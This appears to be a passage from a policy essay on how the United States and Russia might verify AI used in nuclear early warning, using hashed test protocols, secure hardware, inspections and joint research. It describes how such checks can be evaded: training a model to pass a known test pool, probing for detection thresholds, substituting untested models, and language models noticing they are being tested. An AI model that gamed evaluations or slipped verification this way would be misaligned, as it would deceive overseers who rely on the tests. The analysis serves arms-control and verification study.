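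Russia might suspect a hidden weakness in a hash function that Americans had designed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which uses similar tools to track warheads, combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely on the other's.

The two countries then agree on a pool of, say, 50,000 harmless scenarios, such as space launches, missile tests, sensor faults and sunlight on clouds. They draw 3,000 of these at random, but only after the United States has published its model's hash. For the draw, each side picks a secret number and publishes the number's hash, and both reveal their numbers once the two hashes are public. The sum of the numbers determines the draw, so neither side can control the result.

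The test takes place in a sealed facility of a kind that Baker and colleagues describe. The Russians supply and guard the computers, so they know that the computers have not been tampered with. The Americans control the rooms around them and check everything that goes out. The Americans load the model, and the computers recalculate its hash and stop if it differs from the published one. If the hashes match, the computers run the 3,000 scenarios and release one word, pass or fail. Afterwards the Americans destroy the memory. If a pass means no false alarms, it gives 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure rule, that the model would raise a false alarm in fewer than about one in 1,000 of the events in the pool.

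Much of this already works for commercial models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that replaces the guarded building with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of what it has loaded. The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama model through three standard tests of 500 questions each. The tests cost about 22 times as much as on an ordinary graphics chip and ran about 100 times slower, largely because the sealed-off part could not use graphics chips. Newer hardware removes some of that limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers several graphics chips and the links between them.

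The United States might even be able to run the test at home. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove mathematically that a model with secret parameters achieved a stated score on public questions. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) explains how to keep the questions secret as well, by publishing hashes of the model and the questions. Russia could then check the proof on its own computer and would not have to trust any other. Schnabl and colleagues say that such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

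### Where the protocol breaks

Passing a test proves little unless the warning centre runs the same model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues built a system in which the protected computer runs only a model with the correct hash and attaches a signed statement to each answer, linking it to the test. A company's customers could reasonably rely on this, but a rival state could not. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one version of the technology, explains that its guarantees assume that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chip. At an American warning centre, the people who house the machine are the ones Russia suspects, and national laboratories could help them attack it. Hackers have often broken such protections without those advantages. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology.

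Inspectors could instead use the method for choosing a warhead template. They would arrive at short notice, pick a computer in operational use and take a copy of its software to the sealed facility to compare the hashes. Seals on the machine and repeated visits would make it risky to replace the model later. However, a matching hash shows only that the tested model is on that computer, and officers might rely on an untested model running elsewhere.

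Each update changes the hash, so the United States would have to publish a new hash and repeat the test. Russia could learn something from the dates alone, because several updates in quick succession might mean that the Americans had found a serious fault.

The results can also show Russia how to evade the model. Suppose the model reports an attack only when it detects at least a certain number of missiles, between one and 1,024. If Russia could choose the scenarios and get a separate result for each, it could test 512 missiles, then 256 or 768 depending on the result, and keep halving the range until it found the exact threshold after ten tests. It could then plan an attack with one missile fewer, which the model would not report. The Americans can prevent this by combining thousands of scenarios into each result and strictly limiting the number of tests.

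A harder problem is that the Americans can train their model to pass if they know the pool of scenarios. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends keeping a test's content secret from the developer for this reason. But then the Americans would have to let Russia question a secret model without knowing what Russia was asking. Baker and colleagues suggest that a program both sides had examined could restrict what the test does, for example by letting it run the model but not read its parameters. That protects the model fairly well, but the two sides can no longer check whether each other's scenarios are fair.

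The United States and Russia would have reason to disagree about the test scenarios and their correct answers. Russia wants the American model to raise no false alarms, but it has no reason to care whether the model misses a real attack. It could submit a scenario that resembled its own war plan and claim the correct answer was "no attack". A model trained to pass such tests would overlook the attack Russia was actually planning. To object, the Americans would have to explain why the scenario looked dangerous, which would reveal what their sensors can recognise. If the Americans wrote the scenarios themselves, they could choose easy ones.

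The two sides could probably agree to test a model on recordings of real events that both know were harmless. The test would be fair and quite useful, since it would include the kind of sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. It could not include the misread conventional strike described earlier, because nobody has a recording of one. A model that never reported anything would also pass. Russia might not mind that, but its generals would wonder whether the Americans really used such a model.

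These problems are manageable for a narrow classifier that rarely changes, but much worse for a language model used to advise leaders, because its questions often have no agreed right answer and it may detect that it is being tested. Even a flawless test would provide only one of the numbers needed for an event tree.

### Inspecting physical isolation

Inspectors who want to know whether AI can reach the launch path don't have to test any model. They can check whether the device that authenticates orders has a network connection that it shouldn't have, and whether data can travel only one way between the sensors and an AI system. They can also check the size of the hardware. A language model with eight billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes even when engineers store each parameter in only four bits, so it can't fit into a device with a few megabytes of memory. (A network with a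 few hundred artificial neurons could, so this would rule out language models but not all machine learning.)

Inspectors could visit a random sample of sites instead of all of them. Suppose a country has 45 launch control centres and has secretly installed AI in five. Inspectors who visit ten at random have about a 73 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. They would still have to recognise the AI, and Lin's point about disguised code applies to any device large enough to hide a model. The method works best where the equipment is so simple that it has little room to hide one.

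Wiring is also harder to change secretly than software, especially if inspectors leave tamper-evident seals on the cabinets. But an inspection could reveal which cables carry launch orders and where they enter the building, which would show a visitor where to cut them. Monitoring from outside would avoid the visit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world, somewhat as the monitors at the missile plants checked what came out of the gates. At a nuclear command post, however, that traffic is one of the main secrets.

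A state could reduce the exposure by showing its rival a spare authentication device, away from any command post. The rival would then have to trust that the devices in service were the same, which is the template problem again. Even a thorough inspection of the launch path would prove nothing about AI used for warning or advice.

### Joint research

Two governments could also study verification methods together without using their real systems. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear explosions. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. In 1988 scientists from each country went to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there. The two governments settled the verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

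Engineers from both countries might build a mock AI warning system from public satellite data and then try to fool it. They could also compare methods for measuring automation bias or finding faults that several safeguards share. None of this would prove anything about either country's real forces, because a government could take part in every exercise and still connect an untested model to its early-warning network.

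It would also expose very little, although the faults that one side wants to study might hint at problems in its own systems, and a good method for finding a model's weaknesses would also help an attacker. Still, each country is safer if the other's warning system raises fewer false alarms.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, and recommend confidence-building measures of this sort in the meantime. Joint research could include a rehearsal of the hash-and-test protocol with a harmless model, such as one that identifies clouds. Each side would try to cheat and to steal the other's secrets, so both would learn how well the protocol works before either risked a real warning model on it.
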